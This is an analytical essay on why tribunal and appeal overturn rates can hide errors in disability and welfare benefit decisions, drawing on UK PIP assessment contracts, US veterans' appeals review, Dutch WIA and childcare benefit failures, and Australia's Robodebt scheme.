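The company still earns more when it spends less. In the schedule's worked examples, which use invented figures, the target cost for a month is £100,000 and the full fee is £10,000. A company that spends exactly the target makes £10,000. If it spends £90,000, it keeps half the saving and makes £15,000, so a 10% cut in spending raises its profit by half. If it spends £118,000, it bears half the overrun and makes £1,000. It can save money by scheduling consultations better, but also by shortening them. It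 keeps its share of the savings only if it meets its volume targets and has no serious performance failure that year.

The fee depends on fourteen performance measures, and DWP then adjusts it for volume. For each 1% the company falls short of its monthly target for completed assessments, it loses 2.5% of the fee it has earned. If completed assessments fall below a floor, which rises over the life of the contract, it loses the whole fee for the month.

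| Share of volume target met | Fee paid, year 1 | Fee paid, year 2 | Fee paid, years 3 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 65% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

A company that catches up fully by the end of the contract year recovers 90% of the money DWP withheld.

DWP also pays £150 for each PIP assessment above the target if the company is keeping up with incapacity benefit assessments, its other main type, and scores at least 95% for PIP quality. In one of the schedule's examples, a company completes 23,375 PIP assessments in a month against a target of 21,250 and earns an extra £318,750. If its quality score is below 95%, it loses the full amount and cannot recover it later.

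Time with the claimant is much harder to put into a formula. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Agreement relating to the Functional Assessment Service* (2023), its contract with Capita for the Midlands and Wales, requires assessors to give claimants sufficient time to explain how their condition affects them, including on good and bad days, and to avoid an adversarial manner. DWP can count completed assessments from a computer system, but someone has to listen to the consultation or ask the claimant to find out whether the time was sufficient. The contract provides for a claimant satisfaction survey, which can pick up a rushed or hostile interview even when the records look acceptable.

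### Who pays for a reversal

When a tribunal overturns a decision, DWP pays the arrears and the public pays for the hearing. The claimant may have gone without the money for a year. The effect on the assessment company is less direct. The £150 payment depends on volume and the quality score, not on whether a tribunal later overturns the decision.

Even if reversals counted, their timing would weaken the incentive. DWP settles the fee, the shared savings and the payments for extra volume at the end of each contract year. Appeals are slow, so many rulings will arrive after the company has closed its accounts for the assessment.

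Reversals can still matter to a company. Its contract requires it to have processes for sharing the lessons of tribunal appeals with its assessors, and to show that it has improved as a result. A company with a reputation for bad reports may also struggle to win its next contract. These pressures are weaker and slower than a fee that DWP calculates every month.

### What the quality score can miss

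The 95% threshold should stop a company from earning extra money by producing many bad reports, but its effect depends on what the score measures. The clinical standards in Capita's contract name the audit of written reports as the main measure of quality, though they also mention observed assessments and feedback from claimants.

An audit of this kind can create the same problem as a bonus for speed. Assessors can raise their scores by listening better or by writing fuller justifications. They often do both, but when time is short, spending more of it on one leaves less for the other. An auditor who reads only the report will see a polished justification but miss the question that nobody asked, as in Ruth's case.

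The threshold also makes small score differences very valuable. In the schedule's example, a company at 94.8% would gain £318,750 by raising its score 0.2 percentage points. It could do that by correcting bad reports, coaching staff in what auditors look for, or disputing the auditors' marks.

### Auditors on loan from the companies

In November 2026 DWP released the Government Internal Audit Agency's 2021 report on telephone assessments for PIP. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) quotes its main findings. The agency judged that DWP had "effective and comprehensive processes" for assuring report quality and an adequate and effective framework of governance and control. It made only one recommendation.

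According to the same document, DWP's audit team used health professionals seconded from the assessment providers, for up to two years at a time, to check a random sample of reports. DWP sent the results to the providers, which could challenge them. Yet DWP's contracts had described its "independent audit team" as external to the provider and its affiliates. John Slater, a campaigner who spent years pursuing audit data under freedom of information law, called the arrangement "outrageous". Disability News Service said the arrangement casts doubt on years of audits that had shown fewer substandard reports.

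Both findings can be true, because the agency was judging whether DWP had controls and whether they worked as a system, and a well-run system can still rely on people with a conflict of interest. There are also practical reasons for using these people, since someone who has carried out PIP assessments knows how reports go wrong, and a random sample prevents a company from choosing which reports the auditors see.

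The current contract with Capita still provides for secondments. According to the confidentiality form for secondees, they are seconded to work on quality audits or on testing changes to the audit. They take instructions from DWP, do no other work for Capita apart from attending its training, and sign an agreement about conflicts of interest. But they remain employees of Capita, which pays their salaries (refunded by DWP) and handles any disciplinary proceedings. DWP's managers also send Capita reports for the secondees' annual appraisals. An auditor who expects to return to Capita has a reason to avoid antagonising people there, even if nobody applies pressure.

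DWP could reduce the conflict by having auditors check only other companies' reports. The passage quoted from the 2021 report does not show whether it did. Some conflict would remain, because if all the companies lend auditors, they all benefit when auditors are generally lenient.

A company's right to challenge audit results can inflate its score even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors check 1,000 reports, of which 70 are bad, so the true score is 93%. They mistakenly pass 25 bad reports and fail 25 good ones. These mistakes cancel out, so the first score is also 93%. The company then successfully challenges the 25 mistaken failures but has no reason to report the 25 mistaken passes. Its final score is 95.5%, enough to qualify for the £150 payments.

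DWP is now testing changes to its audits. In October 2026 an anonymous source in the department told Disability News Service that the changes would benefit the contractors and could cause auditors to miss safeguarding problems and other serious errors, with potentially fatal consequences. This is one person's opinion, but DWP could check it by having separate teams mark the same reports under the old and new systems. If the team using the new system finds fewer serious errors, a rise in scores after the change would not mean that assessments had improved.

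### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether such reviews reduce errors comes from the United States. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs about their benefits. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a federal court. The Board began scoring the accuracy of its own decisions in fiscal year 1998, according to *Veterans' Benefits*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

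*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examines what this kind of review achieved. For nearly 15 years the Board selected 5 to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court reversed or sent back.

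The researchers obtained administrative data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, they also interviewed officials and used freedom of information law to get internal records. One of the four researchers, David Ames, had headed the Board's quality review office.

The Board advertised an accuracy rate of 94%. The court's reversal rate would not have shown whether that figure was wrong, because the court reviews only the decisions that veterans appeal.

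Random selection allowed a better test because the reviewed and unreviewed drafts were similar on average, so any later difference should be due to the review. If the lawyers were removing errors that mattered to the court, fewer of the reviewed cases should have led to appeals and reversals. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

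The researchers conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. The internal records point to this explanation rather than to the possibility that the Board made few errors for the lawyers to correct. Each error that the lawyers flagged could help a veteran but would also lower the score. An office that wants to report a high score therefore has a reason to define errors narrowly.

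In Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019), Ames calls the accuracy rate an "essentially arbitrary number" that obscured quality problems, and regrets that some of the Board's best lawyers spent their time producing it. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, argue that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no useful way to judge it. A later GAO review found that the Board was checking random drafts and monitoring its results in court, but had not fully assessed what caused its common errors.

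DWP could use the study's method, although the study does not show that the Board's mistakes tended to disadvantage veterans, and lawyers checking legal drafts do a different job from nurses checking PIP reports. DWP already audits random samples of reports, so it could track those claims and compare how often tribunals overturn decisions based on reports that passed and reports that failed. If the rates were the same, the audit score would be a poor guide to the errors that tribunals correct. The comparison would have to exclude failed reports that the company corrected before DWP made its decision.

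### Why appeals cannot reveal a lean

If a system's rewards favour refusals, its assessors are likely to refuse people who qualify more often than they make mistakes in claimants' favour. Appeals cannot establish this, because people rarely challenge a decision that pays them too much.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose an agency becomes stricter and its wrongful refusals rise from 60 to 90 while its wrongful awards fall from 60 to 25. It now makes 115 errors instead of 120, but its appeals record will look worse. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone who qualifies than to pay someone who does not.

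A random audit can count errors in both directions. To test fairness, auditors should compare the share of qualifying people who were refused with the share of non-qualifying people who got an award. The raw numbers of errors can differ even when assessors are equally accurate with both groups. If 700 of 1,000 claimants qualify and assessors misjudge 10% of each group, they will make 70 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful awards, simply because more people qualify. If the error rates were 15% for qualifying people and 5% for the others, assessors would clearly be leaning towards refusal, since the margins of error in a sample of this size would be about three percentage points.

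### Telling rewards apart from overload and poor training

Even when errors clearly lean one way, the rewards may not be the cause. An assessor who misunderstands the rules and ignores pain and recovery time will usually give too few points, whatever the contract pays.

Haste can also lead to refusals. A PIP claimant starts with no points and gains them for difficulties that the assessor identifies, so a rushed interview that misses a difficulty tends to lower the score. A contract that pays for volume could therefore increase refusals even if it doesn't reward them. But rushed assessors may also accept exaggerated accounts without asking further questions, so the overall effect on refusals is uncertain.

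To separate the causes, an auditor can look at when errors rise and what brings them down.

| Cause | When errors should rise | What should reduce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned rewards | When payment terms change, or a company is close to losing a fee or earning a bonus | Different payment terms, with the same staff and caseload |
| Overload | When claims arrive faster than assessors can handle them | More staff or fewer claims |
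| Poor training | Among new assessors, or in activities that the training explains badly | Retraining, with the same pay and caseload |

In practice the causes overlap, because a company about to miss its volume target is probably also short of staff. One way to separate them is to compare reports before and after the volume floor rises. A company that meets 75% of its target receives 37.5% of its fee in the second year of the contract and nothing in the third. If its caseload and staffing stay the same but its reports get worse when the higher floor takes effect, the payment terms are a likely cause. The setting-up phase ended in September 2024, so the third year probably began in autumn 2026. Tribunals will not decide most of that year's appeals until well into 2027 or later, so a random audit would give an earlier answer.

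The £150 payment allows another check. If a company's monthly quality scores often fall just above 95% and seldom just below it, someone may be adjusting reports or marks to reach the threshold, or the company may be working harder when it is close. Independent auditors could re-mark the same reports without knowing the original scores. If their scores did not bunch just above 95%, the original marking would be suspect.

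Comparing companies is harder because each serves a different region, with different rates of illness and different access to advice. Auditors could compare similar claimants who live close to either side of a regional boundary, or give the same anonymised files to assessors at two companies. A large gap in the results would suggest that one company trains or manages its staff badly. Even if the gap were small, the contracts could still be at fault, because the Department for Work and Pensions uses the same payment structure in more than one region, and a bad incentive could affect all the companies equally.

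### What the evidence on PIP supports

The PIP appeal figures discussed so far do not provide any of these tests, because they cannot show whether assessors' errors lean towards refusal or change with the payment terms. DWP audits random samples of reports, but the audits measure the quality of the report, not whether the claimant received the right award. Its published estimates of fraud and error use random samples of people already receiving a benefit, so they leave out people whom DWP wrongly refused.

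The fall in awards from 50% to 44% of new-claim assessments in the year to April 2026 is also inconclusive. The new contracts had been running for some time before the fall began, and changes in who claims, in DWP's guidance or in its case managers' decisions could also have caused it. A test would need to compare similar claimants assessed before and after a known change in rewards.

The payment terms offer little support for the idea of a deliberate target for refusals, which would be the clearest kind of misaligned reward. The £150 for an extra assessment is the same whether the report supports the highest award or none, and the formulas for volume and shared savings do not depend on the outcome either. The government keeps any money saved by refusing a claim. More than half of the initial decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025 were awards, which would be surprising if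 assessors were under heavy pressure to refuse, though it does not rule out a milder bias.

In 2017 DWP disclosed that one of its performance measures for mandatory reconsiderations was that staff should uphold 80% of the original decisions. An internal target like this would not appear in a company's contract. It applied to DWP's own reviewers across several benefits, not to PIP assessors, and did not require anyone to refuse a new claim. But people usually ask for a reconsideration because they want a higher award, so upholding the decision normally means paying them less than they asked for. Like the veterans' board's measure, DWP's made performance look worse whenever reviewers corrected more mistakes.

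## Errors that appeals did not reveal in the Netherlands

Two Dutch benefit systems made errors for years that appeals did not correct. Many people on the WIA, the disability insurance for employees, received the wrong amount and had no practical way of noticing. Parents who claimed childcare benefit knew something was wrong because the tax authority was demanding thousands of euros back, but the judges who heard their appeals interpreted the law the same way the tax authority did.

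### How UWV calculates a WIA benefit

Because the WIA insures lost earnings, the benefits agency UWV needs to know about a claimant's wages as well as their health. Three members of staff take part in the assessment. An insurance physician decides whether the claimant can do any work and, if not, whether this is permanent. A labour expert then estimates what the claimant would be earning now if they had not fallen ill (the reference wage, or *maatmanloon*) and what they could still earn with their limitations. These two amounts give the degree of disability:

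Degree of disability = (reference wage − remaining earning capacity) ÷ reference wage

Finally, a caseworker calculates the daily wage (*dagloon*) from what the claimant earned in the year before the illness. The daily wage determines how much the claimant gets.

The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit, gives the example of three people who could each still earn €1,000. Their reference wages are €1,500, €2,000 and €7,000, so their degrees of disability are 33%, 50% and 86%. The first gets no benefit because the WIA only covers disability of 35% or more, although all three may have the same medical limitations.

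Near a threshold, a small mistake about wages can therefore matter as much as a medical one. Suppose the first person's reference wage should have been €1,560, which would make the degree of disability 36%, enough for a benefit. If the labour expert overlooks €60 of it, UWV refuses the claim even though the physician got everything right.

### What UWV's own checks found

UWV wants at least 95% of the assessments it checks to be correct, and in 2019 exactly 95% were. An error rate of 5% corresponds to about 3,000 of the roughly 60,000 new applications a year. The results then became much worse.

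| Year | Correct | Untraceable | Incorrect | Files checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 2,376 |
| 2020 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 723 |
| 2021 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 183 |
| 2022 | 37% | 29% | 34% | 240 |
| 2023 | 52% | 25% | 23% | 114 |
| 2024 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 132 |

"Untraceable" means that the checker could not tell from the report how the physician or labour expert had reached a conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right.

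The Algemene Rekenkamer warns that the totals for different years are not comparable. Advisers in UWV's districts checked the 2019 files. From 2020 to 2022, national auditors checked much smaller, selected samples that contained only awards. The samples for 2023 and 2024 contained a disproportionate number of files from the new multidisciplinary teams that UWV was evaluating.

Chance cannot explain the rise, since the margin of error was about one percentage point in 2019 and six in 2022. The restriction to awards cannot explain much of it either. Even if awards had made up only half of the 2019 sample and contained all its errors, the error rate among awards would have been just 10%. Stricter auditors, or the way UWV selected the files, could explain more of the rise. Separate figures for the daily wage suggest a real but smaller deterioration. The social affairs minister's progress letter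 to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief mismatch sociaal-medisch beoordelen, hersteloperatie en kwaliteitsverbeteringen UWV* (Ministerie van SZW, 2026), puts the error rate for that calculation at about 5% before 2020 and 12.5% from 2020 to 2024.

The 34% for 2022 is also not an error rate in the sense used so far, because some of the mistakes were administrative and left the benefit unchanged, while some of the untraceable assessments were probably wrong.

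### Why claimants did not object

The Algemene Rekenkamer found no increase in objections to WIA assessments after 2020, though objections should have risen along with the errors if people noticed when their benefit was wrong. Neither UWV's client council nor the National Ombudsman warned of a problem. The Algemene Rekenkamer thinks the most obvious explanation is that the calculation rules are too complicated for claimants to check the result.

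Errors involving the individual choice budget would have been hard for claimants to spot. Many Dutch employees have such a budget, which can include their holiday pay or end-of-year bonus. Until 2022, the wage data that UWV received through the tax authority did not show how employees built up and spent this budget. UWV's staff asked claimants for the details and entered them by hand or used Excel files they had made themselves. As a result, some people whose benefit started after 1 January 2022 received too little or wrongly received nothing. To spot the mistake, a claimant would have needed to know which part of the budget counted, for which months, and what the caseworker had entered.

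The losses were also easy to miss. People whose daily wage was set too low lost an average of €2,745 before tax over the whole period, with individual losses ranging from a few tens of euros to roughly €25,000. Over three years, that average is €76 a month, and new claimants have no earlier WIA payment to compare their benefit with.

Claimants who did object usually disputed how disabled UWV considered them rather than the benefit amount. They know what they can and cannot do, and since 2022 UWV has sent them the physician's report, which they can compare with their own experience. They have nothing similar to compare with a wage calculation. A reviewer who concentrates on the point in dispute may then leave an incorrect daily wage in place.

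In her response to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the minister pointed out that claimants have the right to inspect the calculation and the wage data behind it. She conceded that they have to use this right themselves, and that the rules are very complex even for UWV's staff. The right mainly helps people who already suspect a mistake.

Even a claimant who found an error could lose money by reporting it. Ministerie van SZW (2025), in an earlier progress letter, explains that a back payment normally counts as income in the year it arrives. It can therefore raise the claimant's taxes and reduce their income-related allowances, in some cases by more than the payment itself.

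All this makes one term in the appeal formula, the chance that a wrongly treated person appeals, very small. The overturn rate then depends almost entirely on disputes about other matters.

### Warnings inside the agency

UWV had information that its claimants lacked. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it reassigned the advisers who checked files to carry out assessments. The remaining checks soon found more errors, and late that year UWV's finance department wrote that "production comes before quality". In September 2021 the department told the board that the mistakes affected people's entitlement and the amount and duration of their benefits. It repeated its concerns in March and April 2022. The board then declared preventing errors a high priority and agreed to discuss the subject again, but did not do so until October 2023.

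Managers could play down the results because the checks were too small to show where the errors occurred or how much money they involved. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that people at UWV described the errors as small, administrative or to the client's advantage. It also found that for two years the director of the division responsible for the assessments had sat on the board with that division in their portfolio, which it called a design flaw.

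The ministry's performance indicators covered waiting times, client satisfaction and the lawfulness of payments, but not whether assessments were correct. The ministry also pressed UWV to have each physician complete more assessments. In August 2023 an evaluation found that 23% of the WIA assessments checked were incorrect because of a caseworker's mistake. When civil servants asked about the results, UWV told them that the problem was mainly documentation, and they accepted this. The minister's letter to parliament about the evaluation did not mention the quality results. The errors became public in June 2024.

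The process had become misaligned by putting output ahead of accuracy, rather than by aiming for refusals. Waiting lists and related indicators were enough to shift UWV's attention, even without the payments that British companies can earn for extra assessments. A tribunal would have struggled to detect this because claimants appeal decisions about their own disability, not UWV's neglect of quality checks.

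### How a lawfulness rate stayed near 100%

Throughout this period, UWV reported that almost 100% of its WIA spending was lawful, using an agreed definition that excluded most of the errors.

An unsound judgement by a physician or labour expert did not make a payment unlawful. When a payment was counted as wrong, UWV counted only the incorrect amount, so a benefit of €1,000 that was €10 too high was 1% unlawful. UWV also left out most errors that dated from before the reporting year, although staff usually make wage errors when they first assess a claim. People often stay on the WIA for many years, and fewer than 10% of current benefits began in the reporting year.

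A hypothetical example shows how strong the combined effect is. Suppose that new benefits account for a tenth of spending, that 13% of them are calculated from the wrong daily wage, and that each mistake changes the payment by 5%. The incorrect amount would be 0.065% of total spending, so the agency would report that more than 99.9% was lawful even though about one in eight new claimants was getting the wrong amount.

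In its response to the audit, Ministerie van SZW (2025) agreed that the percentage gives a poor picture of the errors and of the risk to claimants. It said UWV's annual report for 2025 would add the number of errors found in the sample, and it was exploring a different definition. A count of people would be more informative than a share of money, because a small percentage of a disability benefit can matter a great deal to the person living on it.

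### Errors in both directions

UWV awarded 252,081 new WIA benefits from 2020 to 2024. It estimates that it got the daily wage wrong in about 32,770 of them, or 13%, with a plausible range of 5.6% to 15.5%. Between 50% and 63% of the people affected received too little, and the rest, at least 12,000, received too much.

For the reference wage, the Algemene Rekenkamer made its own estimate from UWV's data. It concluded that labour experts had got this wage wrong in about 16,000 of the applications for which they had calculated it, or 13.4%. In around 14,000 of these cases the mistake had no immediate effect but might have one later, for example after a reassessment. In the other 2,000 it decided whether the person got a benefit at all. UWV wrongly refused about 400 people and wrongly made an award to about 1,600. (The report's conclusions give 1,200 for the second group, but only 1,600 fits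 the total and the percentages.)

Four out of five of the decisive mistakes that UWV's labour experts made about this wage were in the claimant's favour. From appeals data alone, the experts would have seemed to lean towards refusal, because only the 400 had a reason to object.

UWV has estimated totals for the whole period only for errors in the two wages. It considers it infeasible to recheck all 220,000 benefits that might contain other errors, so it is unknown whether the WIA system as a whole paid people too much or too little.

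### What the new random audit can detect

In autumn 2024 UWV began a new series of random audits, which its *Overkoepelende Rapportage Kwaliteit Sociaal Medische Dienstverlening* (2025) describes. The national office draws 375 WIA files per round. Teams of physicians, labour experts and caseworkers check files from another district, because UWV assumes that people are less reluctant to point out mistakes made elsewhere. National researchers then recheck 10% of the files. If a file may contain errors, the professionals who made the assessment can add to their reasoning before UWV settles the result.

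In the first four rounds, which covered decisions from August 2024 to July 2025, UWV found that 9 to 11% were incorrect and could not yet classify another 3 to 5%. A decision now counts as incorrect only if the mistake affects the claimant's entitlement or the amount or duration of the benefit, which is a stricter definition than in the older samples. About half of the incorrect decisions contained an error in the daily wage.

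The Ministerie van SZW later reported that the share of incorrect decisions had fallen from 11.5% in the first quarter of 2025 to 8.3% in the fourth. If each round again used 375 files, the margin of error on each figure is about three percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. UWV considered the first two rounds unreliable because districts applied the method differently. It considered the next two better but still not fully reliable.

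The audit is much better at finding wage errors than medical ones. A caseworker's mistake makes the whole decision count as incorrect, but if a checker cannot follow a physician's reasoning, the decision usually counts as "to be determined", since a better explanation might justify it. Checkers may call a colleague's medical conclusion implausible, but not wrong. Objections are better at revealing medical errors, because claimants dispute the medical findings and overlook the wages, so neither source alone would give a reliable picture of WIA decisions.

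### Repairing the daily wages

UWV is now rechecking benefits that may have been calculated from the wrong daily wage. It first used a risk analysis to select 43,000 files. By December 2025 the total had risen to 51,000, because the ministry had decided to include benefits that had already ended. During the first checks, UWV's staff warned that the selection might be missing cases, according to Dagblad010's *UWV breidt onderzoek naar mogelijke fouten WIA-uitkeringen uit* (2026).

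UWV (2026) announced in September that it had widened its criteria and now expected 73,000 benefits to be at risk. It had cleared about 21,000 of these and still had to check some 52,000 by hand. UWV had previously told around 13,000 people that their benefit did not need checking. That message would have given anyone considering an objection a good reason to drop it.

People who received too little will get a one-off payment that does not count as income, so it mostly avoids reducing their allowances. People who received too much will not have to repay it, and UWV will correct only their future benefits. The ministry expected payments to begin in October 2026 and hoped to finish in 2027. It decided not to extend the search to daily wages calculated after 2024, because the error rate for 2025 was 3.0%, lower than before the pandemic.

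For the reference wage, UWV took a narrower approach and set out to examine 1,246 files in which the claimant's degree of disability lay within one percentage point of a threshold. All of these claimants were already receiving a benefit, so UWV could not find the 400 or so people it had wrongly refused one this way.

Objections may become less useful as evidence. The Ministerie van SZW reported in December 2025 that UWV had very little capacity left for medical assessments in objection and appeal cases. For 2026 it planned to concentrate on a small group of people in the most distressing situations. If UWV chooses cases by hardship, the outcomes will be weak evidence of the quality of its other decisions.

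### An error that appeals did expose

Appeals did bring one large WIA error to light. For employees who had periods without wages in the year before they fell ill, UWV calculated the daily wage differently from how it would have for unemployment benefit. UWV had raised the discrepancy with the ministry in June 2021, but the minister did not change the rules. In November 2023 and July 2024, the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for social security, ruled on how UWV should treat these periods. UWV then had to revisit benefits going back to July 2015, and the ministry put the number of files at 76,000.

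Because this mistake was in the rule, the judgments applied to everyone in the same position, whereas a successful objection to a typing error corrects only one benefit. But the first ruling came more than eight years after the first affected benefits.

The correction also caused new mistakes. UWV applied the judgments to new claims immediately, but its software could not yet do the calculation, so caseworkers did it by hand. In the four audit rounds up to July 2025, between 2% and 4% of decisions had the wrong amount because of an error about periods without wages. UWV automated the calculation in August 2025.

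### All or nothing in childcare benefit

In the childcare benefits scandal, parents knew about the decisions against them and many appealed. The tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, paid part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents paid the rest. Toeslagen could later ask them to prove that they had paid their share. If they could not account for the full cost, it set their entitlement for the year at zero and demanded the whole advance back.

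A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €12,000 and receives €10,000 in benefit. They should pay the other €2,000 themselves, but can prove they paid only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they must repay the full €10,000 because of the unproven €500. If entitlement were proportional to the costs they could prove were paid, they would keep about €9,580 and owe about €420.

Software helped determine which parents had to produce this proof. From 2013 Toeslagen used a statistical model that learned from earlier files and gave each application a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, and under the rules a family could lose a year's benefit over a small gap in its paperwork. The model's variables included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using nationality in this way was unlawful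 and discriminatory.

Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one such investigation.

### Courts that shared the agency's reading

Parents who lost their objection at Toeslagen could appeal to a district court and then to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. For years the Division held that the law did not allow Toeslagen to grant a partial entitlement or to reduce a debt on the ground that repayment would ruin the family. District judges who preferred a more lenient reading of the law had to expect Toeslagen to appeal and win.

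On 23 October 2019 the Division abandoned this position. It ruled that parents could be entitled to benefit for the part of the costs they had shown they paid, and that Toeslagen had to weigh the consequences for the family before reclaiming money.

The Division reached its new position by reinterpreting the existing legislation. If that interpretation is right, the law had allowed the milder outcome all along, and many of Toeslagen's earlier reclaims were errors that the courts had approved. The scandal would then be a failure of appeals as well as of parliament, which shares the blame because it passed a strict law without a general hardship clause.

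The judges largely accepted this criticism. The district courts published a review of their own role, *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank*, in October 2021, and the Division followed a month later with *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaak*. Both concluded that the courts had kept to the strict reading for too long. In February 2024 a parliamentary committee of inquiry found in *Blind voor mens en recht* that government, parliament and the judiciary had all failed to protect people, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

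Even when a parent won an appeal, the ruling did not necessarily help other parents. In March 2017 the Division ruled that Toeslagen had wrongly stopped a parent's benefit in the childminding investigation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, then advised her managers that Toeslagen had acted wrongly in the wider case and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. The ruling would have appeared in the statistics as a single overturned decision.

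An overturn rate understates an agency's errors when the court makes the same mistake as the agency. Suppose 100 parents appeal. In 10 cases Toeslagen has made an ordinary mistake, such as miscounting the hours of childcare. In another 60 it has reclaimed the whole benefit when the law, properly read, required it to reclaim only part. A court that agrees with the all-or-nothing rule corrects only the 10 ordinary mistakes, so the overturn rate is 10%. A court that reads the law properly corrects all 70, so the rate is 70%. The agency's decisions are equally bad in both cases, but the lower rate makes them look sound.

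A low overturn rate of this kind can also sustain itself. Lawyers who have watched such appeals fail will advise new clients against bringing them, and the agency can cite each victory as confirmation that it is right. A random audit would not necessarily reveal the errors. UWV's auditors knew the correct calculation, so they could find wage errors that claimants had missed. But auditors who accepted the all-or-nothing rule would have approved the childcare reclaims, just as the courts did.

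## Robodebt and errors built into a calculation

Robodebt also applied a wrong rule to every case, but most of the Australian tribunal decisions that examined the rule rejected it. According to Kyrou, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the scheme's calculation in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. The government kept using the calculation until November 2019.

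The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and operated the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation behind it.

### How averaging created a debt

Australians who work while on income support report their wages every fortnight, and Centrelink reduces the benefit for any fortnight in which they earned too much. Employers also report wages to the tax office, but often as one total for the year.

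The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt checked the wages people reported against their tax records. The program took a person's wages for the year from those records, spread them evenly over the fortnights, and looked for fortnights in which this average was higher than the reported wages. Human Services asked the person to explain the difference, and if they could not, it demanded back part of the benefit for those fortnights.

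Mia, an invented student, earns A$1,400 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, she can earn A$200 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar she earns reduces her benefit by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages earned and reported | A$1,400 | A$0 |
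| Benefit due and paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged wages | A$700 | A$700 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | A$250 | A$250 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$250 |

Mia reported everything correctly and received the right amount, A$6,500 over the year. Averaging makes her appear to owe A$3,250. Human Services could add a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the demand to A$3,575.

If the averages were correct, Centrelink would also have underpaid Mia by A$250 in each fortnight she worked, which would cancel the whole debt. But the program searched only for fortnights in which the average exceeded the reported wage, so it could not find underpayments.

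The calculation gives the right answer for someone who earned A$700 every fortnight. The program averaged wages over the period the employer stated, so it would also have worked for Mia if she had worked in one unbroken stretch and her employer had given the exact dates. But employers only had to state the financial year. The errors therefore affected people with irregular work, such as students and casual workers.

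### Making recipients disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, Human Services treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, explains in its overview chapter (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

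That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to ask a former boss for help or reveal that they had been on benefits.

Many people never replied. Human Services wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and it left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded that the pilot results suggested debts would probably be inaccurate in 60% of the planned reviews.

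Replying did not always help either. Mia might have logged on and confirmed that her annual wage was correct, without any warning that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

This procedure also affected who appealed. People who found their payslips could often get the debt corrected before it reached a tribunal. Robodebt applied averaging mostly to people who had not replied or had not understood the question, and they were probably among the least likely to appeal.

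### Why the method was unlawful

The Social Security Act ties the benefit to a person's income in each fortnight, so that people get help while they are earning nothing. An annual total does not show when the person earned the money. Mia could have earned her A$18,200 through steady work all year, in which case she was overpaid, or through half a year's work, in which case she was not. The department needed evidence of a debt before demanding repayment, and the average was not enough.

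Social Services' lawyers had warned in December 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that an average could support a debt only if other evidence showed a steady income over exactly the same dates. Two months later, in the *Amato* case, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt.

Some people with a Robodebt had under-reported their wages, and their payslips might have shown that they had been overpaid. Every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, but how often the amounts were wrong is still unknown, because the government later cancelled the averaged debts without working out what each person owed.

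### An overturn rate that looked normal

From March 2016 to March 2017, the tribunal set aside the decision in 960 of 2,699 appeals about Centrelink debts, or 36%. Most of the appeals were probably too early to be Robodebt cases, because the full online scheme began only in September 2016 and people had to go through an internal review before appealing.

Figures for Robodebt itself came out in the Australian Senate in 2018. According to the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018), the tribunal had decided 416 appeals between July 2016 and March 2018. It left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141. The overturn rate, counting debts varied or set aside, was again 36%.

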